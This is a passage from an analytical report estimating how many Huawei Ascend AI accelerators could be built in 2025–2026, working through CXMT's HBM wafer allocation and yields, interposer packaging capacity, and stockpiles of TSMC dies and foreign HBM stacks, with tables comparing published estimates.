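A 950DT has half as many stacks as a 910C. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei ships the 96 GB version, with 24 GB in each stack instead of the 910C's 16 GB. Because Huawei's documents list the same bandwidth for the 96 GB and 144 GB versions, Epoch AI reasons that the smaller one probably has shorter stacks rather than fewer. Epoch AI's forecast, measured in H100e, is just over half the size of the one from September 2025.

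Grunewald expected about three and a half times as many stacks as Patel and colleagues but only about twice as many accelerators, because he subtracted packaging losses and they didn't. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM and that 80% of Huawei's packages work. Under those assumptions, 2 million stacks are enough for only 150,000 910Cs.

### Which wafers count towards 2026

Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis. Wang and colleagues estimated that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers per month for HBM at the end of 2025, and that this would rise to nearly 30,000 out of 350,000 by the end of 2026. Multiplying 30,000 by twelve gives 360,000 wafers for the year, which is far too many because CXMT would only approach that monthly rate at the end of the year.

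Epoch AI makes two corrections. It treats the estimates as year-end rates, so CXMT's output is well below 30,000 wafers a month for most of 2026. It also applies its five-month lag from memory wafer to finished Ascend, so wafers started after July don't count toward 2026 output. If the rate rises by the same amount each month, CXMT starts about 7,100 HBM wafers in January and 19,600 in July. Those seven months total about 93,000 wafers, roughly a quarter of the 360,000 that a full year at 30,000 a month would give. This agrees with Epoch AI's statement that the two corrections cut its estimate by a factor of four.

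The agreement also suggests that Epoch AI counts few or no wafers from 2025. But with a five-month lag, wafers started between August and December 2025 also become accelerators in 2026. Including them at 5,000 per month would add 25,000 wafers, and the corrections would then cut the estimate by a factor of three. Leaving them out is reasonable if CXMT used them for trials and samples.

The next table shows how much the choice matters. It uses the 120-square-millimetre die and the yields from Wang and colleagues. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT (Epoch AI's figure), and that 80% of packages work.

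| Wafers counted | Number | CXMT stacks (millions) | Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started January–July 2026 | 93,000 | 1.5 | 260,000 |
| Started August 2025–July 2026 | 118,000 | 1.9 | 330,000 |
| Started in calendar 2026 | 222,000 | 3.6 | 610,000 |
| Year-end rate for twelve months | 360,000 | 5.8 | 990,000 |

The result for January to July is within 10% of Epoch AI's 240,000, so the assumed die size and yields are, together, close to those Epoch AI used. The same wafer forecast can therefore produce estimates from 1.5 million to 5.8 million stacks. The upper estimate is not far from Grunewald's 7 million, although he may have calculated his total differently.

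The length of the lag matters because CXMT starts more wafers each month. A four-month lag would add August's wafers and raise the count by 23%, while a six-month lag would lower it by 21%. The timing of the expansion matters even more. If CXMT stayed at 5,000 wafers per month through July and then expanded quickly, it could still reach 30,000 in December, but only 35,000 wafers would count, enough for 96,000 accelerators.

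### How many wafers CXMT gives to HBM

Korean media reported a much larger allocation. According to Wccftech, MK reported that CXMT planned to give 20% of its production, about 60,000 wafers, to HBM3. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* relayed an ET News report that CXMT was converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM. DIGITIMES projected total capacity of 290,000 to 300,000 wafers per month in 2026, so the 60,000 is evidently a monthly figure. It is twice what Wang and colleagues expected for the end of the year.

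A planned allocation doesn't show when the converted lines will start. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that CXMT had not yet built out the tooling to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Applying the planned 60,000 wafers a month to all of 2026 would give 720,000 wafers, nearly eight times the 93,000 counted under Epoch AI's method.

CXMT also had a commercial reason to delay. A severe shortage had pushed up the price of ordinary DRAM, and the company's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026. Each wafer it switched to HBM would produce less than a third as many bits and, at CXMT's yields, very little profit. Wang and colleagues still expected CXMT to switch some wafers because they assumed the government would press for it, so their figure of 30,000 wafers is partly a guess about Chinese industrial policy.

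CXMT would have to start even faster to meet Grunewald's forecast. At 16 working stacks per wafer, 7 million stacks take more than 400,000 wafers, or about 35,000 in each month that counts toward the forecast. If CXMT's overall yield were 60% instead of 25%, about 15,000 wafers per month would be enough.

### Yield and Huawei's share

Better evidence on yield came in October 2026, when Reuters reported in *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) that as little as 20% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, according to two people familiar with the matter. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, gives Reuters' full range as 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the market leader.

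This range is centred on the 25% that Wang and colleagues assumed four months earlier, but their figure was for HBM3. Reuters used the word "chips", so the people may have meant either dies or stacks. If they meant finished stacks, the January–July wafers would be enough for 210,000 to 310,000 accelerators. If they meant dies, and 70% of stacks then survived assembly, the range would be 150,000 to 220,000. The comparison with SK Hynix doesn't settle the question, because the 70% given for SK Hynix could also refer to either.

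CXMT's HBM3E may also be slower than its name suggests. One of the people told Reuters that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Neither a count of working stacks nor a total in H100e captures that difference.

Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei's share of the supply falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers expand. CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to several designers by October, according to Popa. Alibaba, which is developing its own accelerators, is a major CXMT customer and owns nearly 4% of the company, so it may have a strong claim on the memory. If Huawei got 60% of CXMT's output in 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 would fall to about 200,000. XMC accounts for about 28,000 of the 240,000, so even a large error in its output would change the total by much less.

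### What CXMT had delivered by late 2026

CXMT originally planned to start mass production of HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027, DIGITIMES reported in October 2025. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei and other Chinese designers had received samples. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that Chinese HBM was still in early verification that month, and that technical barriers and requirements to use Chinese suppliers were delaying mass production.

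CXMT then postponed HBM3 to the second half of the year, Mujtaba reported in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. In June, Wang and colleagues believed the company was still struggling to supply 8-high HBM3 reliably and might skip that generation.

HBM3E, however, came earlier than planned. In late August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making it in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this risk production, which means manufacturing before the process has passed all its qualification tests, and suggested that mass production could follow in 2027. At the end of October, one of Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin within two months. In late November, Downing still found no Chinese company making HBM in volume.

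This sequence makes all three forecasts look too high. Stacks from a production line that opened in November or December could hardly reach finished accelerators by the end of the year, so any CXMT memory in 2026 Ascends would have to come mostly from trial production. The scenario in which CXMT stayed at 5,000 wafers per month through July fits the reports better than a steady rise does. That scenario gives 96,000 accelerators, which may still be too high because it assumes that Huawei could use stacks from a process still in trials.

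The higher figures could still be right if CXMT and Huawei started a custom HBM product earlier without the journalists' sources knowing. The reports concern HBM3 and HBM3E, which follow industry standards, while Huawei uses memory of its own design in the Ascend 950 series. Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to make custom HBM for Huawei. An earlier start would also explain why Huawei was shipping HBM without naming a supplier, but smuggled foreign dies or stacks would explain it equally well. Stan described a smuggling route through Hong Kong that used decoy processors.

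### Checking the count from outside

Several of these estimates share sources. Epoch AI's wafer series comes from SemiAnalysis, so its result can't confirm the SemiAnalysis forecast, and an error in the 30,000 figure would affect both. Popa's yield range comes from Reuters, and the Korean reports of a 20% allocation may all come from the same people. The main separate sources of evidence are SemiAnalysis's model, the Korean reports, the people who spoke to Reuters and The Information, and CXMT's filings.

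CXMT had to publish accounts and plans when it applied to list its shares in Shanghai. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary DRAM made up roughly 99% of its 2025 revenue of about $8.6 billion, leaving some $86 million for everything else. At $15 per GB, the price Epoch AI uses for smuggled HBM, $86 million is the revenue from at most 360,000 stacks of 16 GB, enough for 36,000 910Cs at 80% packaging yield. The filings therefore support the view that CXMT sold very little HBM in 2025.

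The same test will be much weaker for 2026. Wang and colleagues expected CXMT's revenue to exceed $50 billion because of rising DRAM prices, and 1% of $50 billion is $500 million. At $15 per GB, that would cover 1.4 million stacks of 24 GB, about as many as Epoch AI's method gives for CXMT's whole HBM output. If CXMT's accounts again showed 99% of revenue coming from ordinary DRAM, its HBM output could therefore match Epoch AI's estimate or be close to zero. A higher HBM price would lower the limit on the number of stacks, and Reuters' sources expected CXMT's product to cost more than foreign equivalents.

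The prospectus does not mention HBM. It assigns about 70% of the planned proceeds to production lines and DRAM technology and the rest to research. This conflicts with Newsquawk's statement that the listing would help expand HBM lines, although CXMT could pay for HBM from its profits. CXMT may also have preferred not to advertise a product that American controls target.

Equipment purchases can show whether CXMT is preparing to expand. The machines that etch and fill through-silicon vias are the most informative, because ordinary DRAM doesn't need them. American controls cover some of these tools, but Patel and colleagues reported that CXMT could still buy leading equipment for making vias from Japanese suppliers, and that it had stockpiled several years' worth of tools in 2024. Deliveries could therefore precede production by years, and a count of machines would give an upper limit on output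 rather than an estimate. Chinese toolmakers such as Naura are also developing HBM assembly equipment, and foreign trade data would miss purchases from them.

A teardown of a 950DT could identify the maker of its memory if the dies carry recognisable markings or circuit patterns. It would also show the number of layers and the size of each die. If the die measured 160 square millimetres instead of the assumed 120, a wafer would hold 389 dies rather than 528, and the estimated number of CXMT stacks would fall by about a quarter.

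## Packaging: how many finished accelerators the assembly lines can deliver

The third component count is packaging capacity. Companies usually state it in wafers per month, but these wafers hold interposers instead of logic or memory dies. The conversion is

accelerators per year = packaging wafers per month × 12 × accelerators per wafer × packaging yield

An analyst can estimate the number of accelerators per wafer from the package design. For Chinese lines, the analyst has to assume the packaging yield and take the number of wafers from company accounts and expansion plans.

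### From blank wafer to package

Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*, described the steps of CoWoS-S, the main version of TSMC's process. A factory makes copper-filled vias, like those in HBM dies, partway through a blank silicon wafer and adds several layers of wiring on top. This silicon and wiring, called the interposer, has no transistors. A bonding machine then places tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the wafer, an oven melts the solder beneath them, and resin fills the gaps. Technicians grind the back of the wafer until the copper shows, add solder bumps and saw the wafer into separate pieces. They mount each piece on a substrate that connects it to the circuit board.

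Packaging takes roughly eight weeks, which delays output but doesn't reduce the monthly rate. A line that starts 5,000 wafers per month has about 9,000 in progress at any time. The rate depends on the slowest step, which may take longer for some designs than for others. A wafer that needs 192 placements takes 13% more bonding time than one that needs 170, so if bonding is the slowest step, the line can process proportionally fewer wafers per month.

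### Accelerators per wafer

To find how many packages fit on a wafer, Epoch AI lays out each accelerator's logic dies and HBM stacks, allowing 11 by 11 millimetres per stack, and estimates the size of the interposer beneath them. The same method works for the Ascend 910C. Each of its two interposers carries one 665-square-millimetre die and four HBM stacks, which together cover 1,149 square millimetres. Adding 25% for gaps and margins gives an interposer of about 32 by 45 millimetres.

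The formula for dies per wafer gives 31 such interposers, but it is crude for pieces this large. A grid that excludes the outer 3 millimetres of the wafer fits 34. A 910C needs two, so one wafer is enough for 17 accelerators before losses. The table applies the same method to other designs, for a line that processes 5,000 wafers per month with a packaging yield of 80%.

| Design | Interposer size (mm) | Accelerators per wafer | Accelerators per year |
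|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 32 × 45 | 34 | 1.6 million |
| Ascend 910C | two of 32 × 45 | 17 | 820,000 |
| 910C on a single interposer (hypothetical) | 64 × 45 | 16 | 770,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 34 × 47 | 32 | 1.5 million |

The 950DT may also carry separate dies for communication, which would need a larger interposer, so fewer would fit on each wafer. Even so, an analyst can't convert a capacity of 5,000 wafers per month into a number of accelerators without knowing which accelerator the line is packaging. Huawei's move from the 910C to the 950DT would nearly double the number of accelerators without new machines, but it would raise total computing power only from about 650,000 to 770,000 H100e.

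### The scrap link

A failed package usually wastes its dies and memory, so Epoch AI divides by the packaging yield when it calculates how many logic wafers, how much HBM and how many packaging wafers a given number of accelerators needs. At a packaging yield of 80%, each working 910C uses up an average of 2.5 logic dies and 10 HBM stacks, although it contains only 2 dies and 8 stacks.

An error in this yield changes all three counts by the same proportion. Suppose Huawei has 1.2 million logic dies, 4 million HBM stacks and 30,000 packaging wafers for 910Cs.

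| Packaging yield | 910Cs from logic dies | 910Cs from HBM stacks | 910Cs from packaging wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 420,000 | 350,000 | 357,000 |
| 80% | 480,000 | 400,000 | 408,000 |
| 97% | 582,000 | 485,000 | 495,000 |

The memory and packaging counts agree to within 2% in every row, although the estimate ranges from 350,000 to 485,000. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the analyst chose the right yield.

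Packaging faults waste fewer logic dies and memory stacks if the assembler finds some of the faults early. When an interposer fails a test before any chips are mounted on it, only the interposer is lost. If 90% of interposers pass that test and 89% of the assembled packages then work, the overall yield is 80%, but the yield to apply to the logic and memory counts is 89%. Using 80% would make both counts about a tenth too low.

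The 910C's two interposers add another ambiguity. If 80% is the yield of each assembled interposer, and Huawei can't test them before joining them, only 64% of finished 910Cs work. If Huawei can test them first, a bad interposer wastes one die and four stacks, but the other interposer remains usable.

### Yields assumed for Chinese lines

Grunewald assumes a packaging yield of 70% for Huawei and Epoch AI assumes 80%, both well below the 95% to 99% that Epoch AI uses for CoWoS-S. A yield of 80% would raise Grunewald's 2026 forecast from 590,000 accelerators to about 670,000. A yield of 97% would raise Epoch AI's figure for accelerators with Chinese HBM from 240,000 to 290,000.

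A yield of 70% or 80% for the 910C would have to come from something other than the size of the package, such as less experience, poorer equipment or the extra step of joining two interposers. In *高端先进封装*, a brokerage report on advanced packaging, Chen and Chen (2025) explained that yields fell as TSMC's silicon interposers grew, and that TSMC developed two other versions of CoWoS partly in response. But the 910C's interposers aren't especially large. Nvidia's H200 has a bigger logic die and six memory stacks on one interposer, and it belongs to the generation for which Epoch AI uses a yield of 95% to 99%.

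That last explanation would affect the 910C but not a 950DT with a single interposer. If each half of a 910C had a 90% chance of working and Huawei couldn't test the halves separately, about 81% of 910Cs would work, close to Epoch AI's figure. The same line might then reach a 90% yield for the 950DT, which would raise Epoch AI's 240,000 to 270,000.

Packaging yields can also change quickly. CoWoS-L, the version Nvidia uses for its Blackwell accelerators, had low yields at first, but a change to the masks that print the circuit patterns fixed the problem by late 2024. A single yield percentage for a whole year of Chinese production could therefore be wrong for both the start and the end of the year.

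### Chinese packaging capacity

The best-documented Chinese supplier is SJ Semiconductor, which SMIC and the packaging company JCET founded as a joint venture in 2014. SMIC sold its stake in 2021. According to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026), the research firm Gartner ranked SJ Semiconductor tenth in the world and fourth in China among packaging and testing companies in 2024.

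In mainland China, SJ Semiconductor dominates 2.5D packaging, which joins dies side by side on an interposer. *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (Chen and Li, 2025), a brokerage summary of the company's listing prospectus, put its share of mainland 2.5D revenue at about 85% in 2024. TrendForce reported that its worldwide share was about 8%.

If nearly all of SJ Semiconductor's multi-die packaging revenue that year came from 2.5D work, the remaining 15% of the Chinese market was worth only about 350 million yuan, or $50 million. China's older packaging companies, JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, would have had to share that with everyone else. Patel, Xie and Wong listed JCET among the firms expanding alternatives to CoWoS in 2023. Epoch AI cites all three companies as evidence of China's strength in packaging but doesn't give their capacities. A packaging line that Huawei ran for itself might not appear in the market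 shares, because it would have no outside customers. Neither the market shares nor Epoch AI's analysis is enough to estimate the capacity of Huawei or the three older companies.

Chen and Li described an 8.4 billion yuan expansion project at SJ Semiconductor that would add 16,000 wafers per month of multi-die packaging. If every wafer carried Ascends, that would be enough for 2.6 million 910Cs or 4.9 million 950DTs per year at an 80% yield. But the 16,000 wafers also cover a stacked package for phone processors. The same project would add 80,000 wafers per month of bumping, which puts tiny metal contacts on finished wafers. Bumping is only one step in packaging, so treating that number as packaging capacity would overestimate it fivefold.

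### Estimating output from revenue

These planned additions don't show how much SJ Semiconductor packages now, but its revenue allows a rough estimate, as TSMC's does for logic wafers. Multi-die packaging brought in 1.78 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. Its half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告* (2026), shows that this grew 2.6% in the first half of 2026, to about 1.83 billion yuan, or $267 million at the exchange rate The Star used. Epoch AI prices a CoWoS-S wafer at $12,000. At that price, SJ Semiconductor packaged about 22,000 wafers in six months, or 3,700 per month.

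For comparison, Epoch AI's median forecast for 2026, which starts from memory and counts HBM from all sources, includes 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. With the interposer sizes above and an 80% yield, these accelerators would need about 44,000 wafers over the year, which is also about 3,700 per month.

The close match is partly luck. SJ Semiconductor may charge much less than TSMC, or more, and raising the assumed price from $8,000 to $16,000 per wafer lowers the estimate from 5,600 to 2,800 wafers per month. Chen and Li say some customers supply their own interposers, which presumably lowers the revenue from each wafer. Part of the revenue comes from phone packages, which are cheaper than 2.5D ones. Other Chinese designers also sell accelerators that need this kind of packaging, so Huawei can't have all of SJ Semiconductor's capacity unless those designers use other suppliers. The forecast's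 requirement may also be too low, because it leaves out the 950PR, the Ascend without HBM, whose two compute dies may also sit on an interposer.

If none of the revenue came from other customers, the price range above makes it consistent with anything from 460,000 910Cs to 1.7 million 950DTs per year. The estimate is still useful because it doesn't assume how many Ascends Huawei made. It would count against a claim that SJ Semiconductor alone was packaging 5 million 910Cs a year, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 500,000 from a million.

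### Whether packaging limits Huawei

Epoch AI doesn't count Chinese packaging capacity separately. It assumes HBM remains the binding constraint and notes that its forecasts of output from Chinese HBM would be upper bounds if packaging or logic limited output instead. The assumption is easier to defend over several years than over a few months, because packaging lines can expand fast. SJ Semiconductor's multi-die revenue rose from 86 million yuan in 2022, when it was still running trials, to 2.08 billion in 2024. TSMC's CoWoS capacity more than quadrupled in the two years to the end of 2025.

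Putting up a new building still takes time. SJ Semiconductor broke ground on two more sites in May and June 2026, at a planned cost of almost 20 billion yuan, and neither is likely to affect that year's output. The project that would add 16,000 wafers per month had been on Jiangsu province's list of major projects since 2023.

Export controls cover some packaging tools but not others. Epoch AI's list of equipment for stacking dies marks the tools for bonding and dicing as uncontrolled, but those that line and fill vias as controlled. Silicon interposers also require these via tools. Patel, Xie and Wong noted that packaging companies outside the big chipmakers generally buy their interposers from a foundry, so a Chinese assembler could have bonding machines sitting idle because it has too few interposers. Interposer size can also be a limit. SJ Semiconductor's main 2.5D process can make interposers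 up to about three times the largest area that a lithography machine prints at once, or roughly 2,570 square millimetres. That is ample for a 950DT or half a 910C, but too small for the hypothetical 910C on a single interposer.

The company's accounts give mixed evidence on whether packaging has been scarce. Chen and Li reported that its multi-die lines ran closer to capacity in the first half of 2025 than in 2024, so they had spare capacity in 2024. The weak growth in the first half of 2026 fits Epoch AI's forecast, in which the number of Ascends with HBM falls from about 800,000 to 750,000 and the 950PR accounts for all of the increase in Huawei's output. But SJ Semiconductor reported that core materials for multi-die packaging were in short supply in China. If those materials included interposers or substrates, packaging itself may have limited production.

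## Huawei's 2024–2025 output and the stockpiles of foreign dies and memory

Many of the parts in Huawei's 2024 and 2025 accelerators came from stockpiles of foreign components. Huawei had acquired close to 3 million logic dies from TSMC through another company, and Chinese buyers had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect. Estimates of how many Ascend accelerators Huawei made or shipped in 2025 range from 200,000 to more than 800,000.

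### Published figures for 2025

The lowest figure came from US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. TrendForce reported on 5 June 2025 that he had put China's output at about 200,000 advanced chips, such as those used in AI training or smartphones. The number can't include phone chips, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones. A week later, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, a congressman asked Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler whether this was the government's formal estimate and whether it covered all Chinese AI chips or only Huawei's.

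Kessler answered that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) shortened this to say that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000, but Kessler had given an upper limit on capacity. He did not specify in his answer whether that limit included accelerators built from dies Huawei already had.

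Bloomberg's own reporting gave higher numbers. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a September 2025 Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News, cited people familiar with Huawei's plans who expected about 300,000 910Cs that year: 200,000 for sale and 100,000 for Huawei's cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. They put the whole Ascend line at up to 1 million dies. These projections included dies in inventory and allowed for expected yield losses.

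The die figure shows that the 910C was only part of Huawei's total. For 2026, the same people expected 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a newer accelerator with four, which exactly accounts for their estimate of 1.6 million dies. In 2025, 300,000 910Cs would use 600,000 dies, and the other 400,000 would be enough for 400,000 910Bs, for a total of up to 700,000 accelerators. That matches Mizuho's May forecast, although TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports that the forecast includes the 910A, which went out of production in 2020.

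Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. They counted accelerators with dies from either TSMC or SMIC, and considered the official figure of 200,000 far too low. Their 2025 total is only 15% above the 700,000 implied by Bloomberg's reporting, but it includes many more 910Cs, so it represents about 1.46 million dies, 46% more than Bloomberg's upper figure.

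Epoch AI later put Huawei's 2025 production at 800,000, but this is weak confirmation because Epoch AI builds its Huawei volumes from other analysts' estimates. A better check is the market research firm IDC's count of about 812,000 Huawei accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, reported in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* gives 1.65 million for all Chinese vendors, in a market of about 4 million. IDC's category may include Huawei products outside the 910 series, and some of the cards may contain accelerators finished in 2024. Neither seems enough to bring 812,000 down to 200,000.

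| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts | TSMC dies included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Ascend production capacity | Not stated |
| Mizuho, May 2025 | 700,000 | 910-series shipments, forecast | Not stated |
| Bloomberg's sources, September 2025 | 300,000 | 910C production, planned | Yes, if in inventory |
| Bloomberg's sources, September 2025 | up to 1 million | Dies for all Ascends | Yes, if in inventory |
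| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | Ascends shipped, partly forecast | Yes |
| IDC, after the end of the year | 812,000 | Huawei cards shipped in China | Yes, whatever their origin |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | Ascends produced | Yes |

Mixing up these categories has led to errors. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, December 2025) uses 400,000 910Cs as the high end of public estimates and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive case. It also attributes to SemiAnalysis a figure of 200,000 to 300,000 finished accelerators for 2025, but the SemiAnalysis post gives 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026.

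Official estimates had meanwhile risen sharply. In a letter to Lutnick that month, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a Bloomberg report on the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 accelerator to China. According to the report, officials making the decision considered estimates that 910C capacity would rise to "a few million" in 2026. Even if every package worked, two million 910Cs would need 16 million HBM stacks, more than Chinese firms' total stockpile.

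### Nearly 3 million dies from TSMC

American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Huawei got around the rules through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered the dies from TSMC in its own name. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo because the chip matched one found in the Ascend 910B. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips of this design and that they had probably reached Huawei. SemiAnalysis's figure is 2.9 million.

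Government officials gave CSIS a lower figure of more than 2 million dies in March 2025. IFP, a Washington think tank, used the same figure and concluded that Huawei's stockpiles were enough for around a million 910Cs. That estimate doesn't account for packaging losses. People in the industry told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, so 2 million dies would make 750,000 working accelerators.

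The value of Huawei's purchases gives a rough check on the number of dies. Patel and colleagues put its purchases through Sophgo at about $500 million. South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* reports that the fine could be up to twice the value of the transactions, so a penalty of more than $1 billion also implies purchases of at least $500 million. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, which have room for 4 million dies. A yield of about 72% would give Huawei 2.9 million working dies.

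A 72% yield is high for such a large die but possible. CSIS puts the share of flawless dies at 41.5% when Nvidia moved its processors to the same TSMC process in 2020. TSMC had several years to improve the process before making Huawei's dies, and Huawei could also use dies with a few cores switched off. The 2.9 million might instead be every die that TSMC printed, including the defective ones. At a 72% yield, about 2.1 million of those would have worked, which would match what the officials told CSIS. That would be enough for at most 1.05 million 910Cs instead of 1.45 million.

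TSMC stopped making the dies in October 2024. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced the Foundry Rule, which requires contract manufacturers to get a licence to make advanced chips for designers that aren't approved. Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still getting wafers through another company, but couldn't verify it.

The stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies may have been large enough to supply every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025, even if SMIC contributed none. SemiAnalysis estimates shipments for those years that would contain about 2 million dies, if nearly all the 2024 units were 910Bs. At a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million dies to make those units, leaving about 400,000.

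Total output is therefore very weak evidence of how much SMIC produced. McGuire noted that nobody outside knows how many 910Bs and 910Cs were made entirely in China, and suggested the number might be close to zero. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million Ascend dies in 2025 alone. If they were right, Huawei ended the year with almost 3 million dies it had no memory for, enough for well over a million 910Cs. Its shipments in 2024 and 2025 would be the same if McGuire were right instead.

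### What the teardowns found

Physical evidence supports a large role for TSMC. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that every one contained TSMC dies. TechInsights (2025) said in August that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C, and Bloomberg reported the results on 3 October.

The full article, reproduced on a forum as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, describes HBM from Samsung in one sample and from SK Hynix in another. Both were HBM2E, an older generation. TSMC said the dies appeared to be the kind TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer product. TSMC's account fits a stockpile better than continued supply. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei in 2020, and Samsung said it had no business relationships with the restricted companies. Both statements could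 be true if Huawei bought the memory through intermediaries. Bloomberg could not establish when or how Huawei had obtained it.

The more of these samples there are, the stronger the evidence they provide about the rest of Huawei's output. If a share q of all Ascend processors contain TSMC dies, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all do is qⁿ. With five samples, the chance is 3% if q is 50% and 33% if q is 80%. Five matching samples would therefore be good evidence that TSMC supplied most of the dies, but SMIC could still have supplied a fifth of them. The actual samples also weren't random. Investigators probably got early units, and Huawei had reason to use its better-yielding TSMC dies first.

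### Thirteen million memory stacks

Huawei had several months' warning of the American controls on memory because the plan leaked to Bloomberg in August 2024, according to CSIS. The Commerce Department announced the rule on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in that last month, out of 11.4 million that it supplied directly. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. Samsung had stock available because it had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator designers.

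The two main accounts disagree about what the rule covered. Patel and colleagues write that it applied to anything more advanced than HBM2E, while Bloomberg reported in its teardown article that it applied to HBM2 and everything newer. Bloomberg's description fits later events better. After the rule took effect, distributors allegedly went to great trouble to get HBM2E into China, which would have been unnecessary if the rule had allowed it.

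People in the industry told CSIS that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for at least a year of planned production. That is consistent with the larger estimate, 13 million stacks. If Huawei received 80% of them, as Epoch AI assumes, it had 10.4 million. The 2025 shipments that SemiAnalysis estimates would need 7.3 million stacks at an 80% packaging yield, so the stockpile would last about 17 months at that rate.

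### Comparing the two stockpiles

The 2.9 million dies were enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs, and the 13 million memory stacks were enough for about 1.6 million. At an 80% packaging yield, those figures fall to 1.16 million and 1.3 million.

The 910B and 910C both use four memory stacks per die, so Huawei needed 11.6 million stacks to use all 2.9 million foreign dies, whatever mix of the two products it made. China's 13 million stacks would have covered that, with 1.4 million left over. But if Huawei received only 80% of them, its 10.4 million stacks were enough for 2.6 million dies, and memory would have run out first even without any dies from SMIC. Which of the two foreign stockpiles limited Huawei's output therefore depends on the assumed split of memory among Chinese companies.

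The two totals are close enough to make each other more plausible, since a company with 2.9 million dies would try to buy about 11.6 million stacks. They don't confirm how many accelerators Huawei made. With these stocks, Huawei could have built 300,000 910Cs in 2025 or a million, depending on how fast it packaged the parts and how many it saved for later.

### How much memory was left for 2026

Epoch AI estimated the remaining stock by subtracting the stacks Huawei had used from its 10.4 million. It assumed that Huawei had built 300,000 910Bs, containing 1.2 million stacks, and 610,000 910Cs, containing 4.88 million, in late 2024 and 2025. These chips contain 6.08 million stacks in total, but at an 80% packaging yield Huawei would have used 7.6 million, including those lost in failed packages.

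That leaves 2.8 million stacks. Eight per package makes 350,000 packages, of which 80% work, so the remaining memory is enough for 280,000 910Cs. The whole calculation can be written as

910Cs left = Huawei's share × packaging yield × 1,625,000 − 760,000

The first number is 13 million stacks divided by eight. The second is the 610,000 Ascend 910Cs plus half the number of 910Bs, since each 910B uses half as much memory as a 910C.

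| | 70% packaging yield | 80% packaging yield | 90% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei gets 70% of the stacks | 36,000 | 150,000 | 264,000 |
| Huawei gets 80% | 150,000 | 280,000 | 410,000 |
| Huawei gets 90% | 264,000 | 410,000 | 556,000 |

Changing either assumption by ten percentage points changes the estimate by 130,000, because the estimate is a small difference between two large numbers. Huawei's stacks would have been enough for 1.04 million working 910Cs in total, and Huawei had already used the equivalent of 760,000, leaving enough for 280,000. A change of 130,000 is one-eighth of the total but almost half of the remainder. With the 75% packaging yield reported by CSIS, the remaining stock would be enough for 215,000.

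The balance can also rule out some combinations of packaging yield and Huawei share. At an 80% yield, a share below 58% makes the result negative, which means Huawei would have needed other memory to build as many accelerators as Epoch AI assumes.

The start date of the count is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes the 13 million stacks built up in the last few months of 2024, so it subtracts only what Huawei used from late 2024 onward. Patel and colleagues describe the 13 million as what China had procured, which could include memory that went into Ascends earlier in 2024. If it does, the memory in all 507,000 units shipped that year should be subtracted. Counting those units as 910Bs, and adding 152,000 more for 2025, reduces the remainder from 280,000 to about 100,000.

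### Why a production count fails without the stocks

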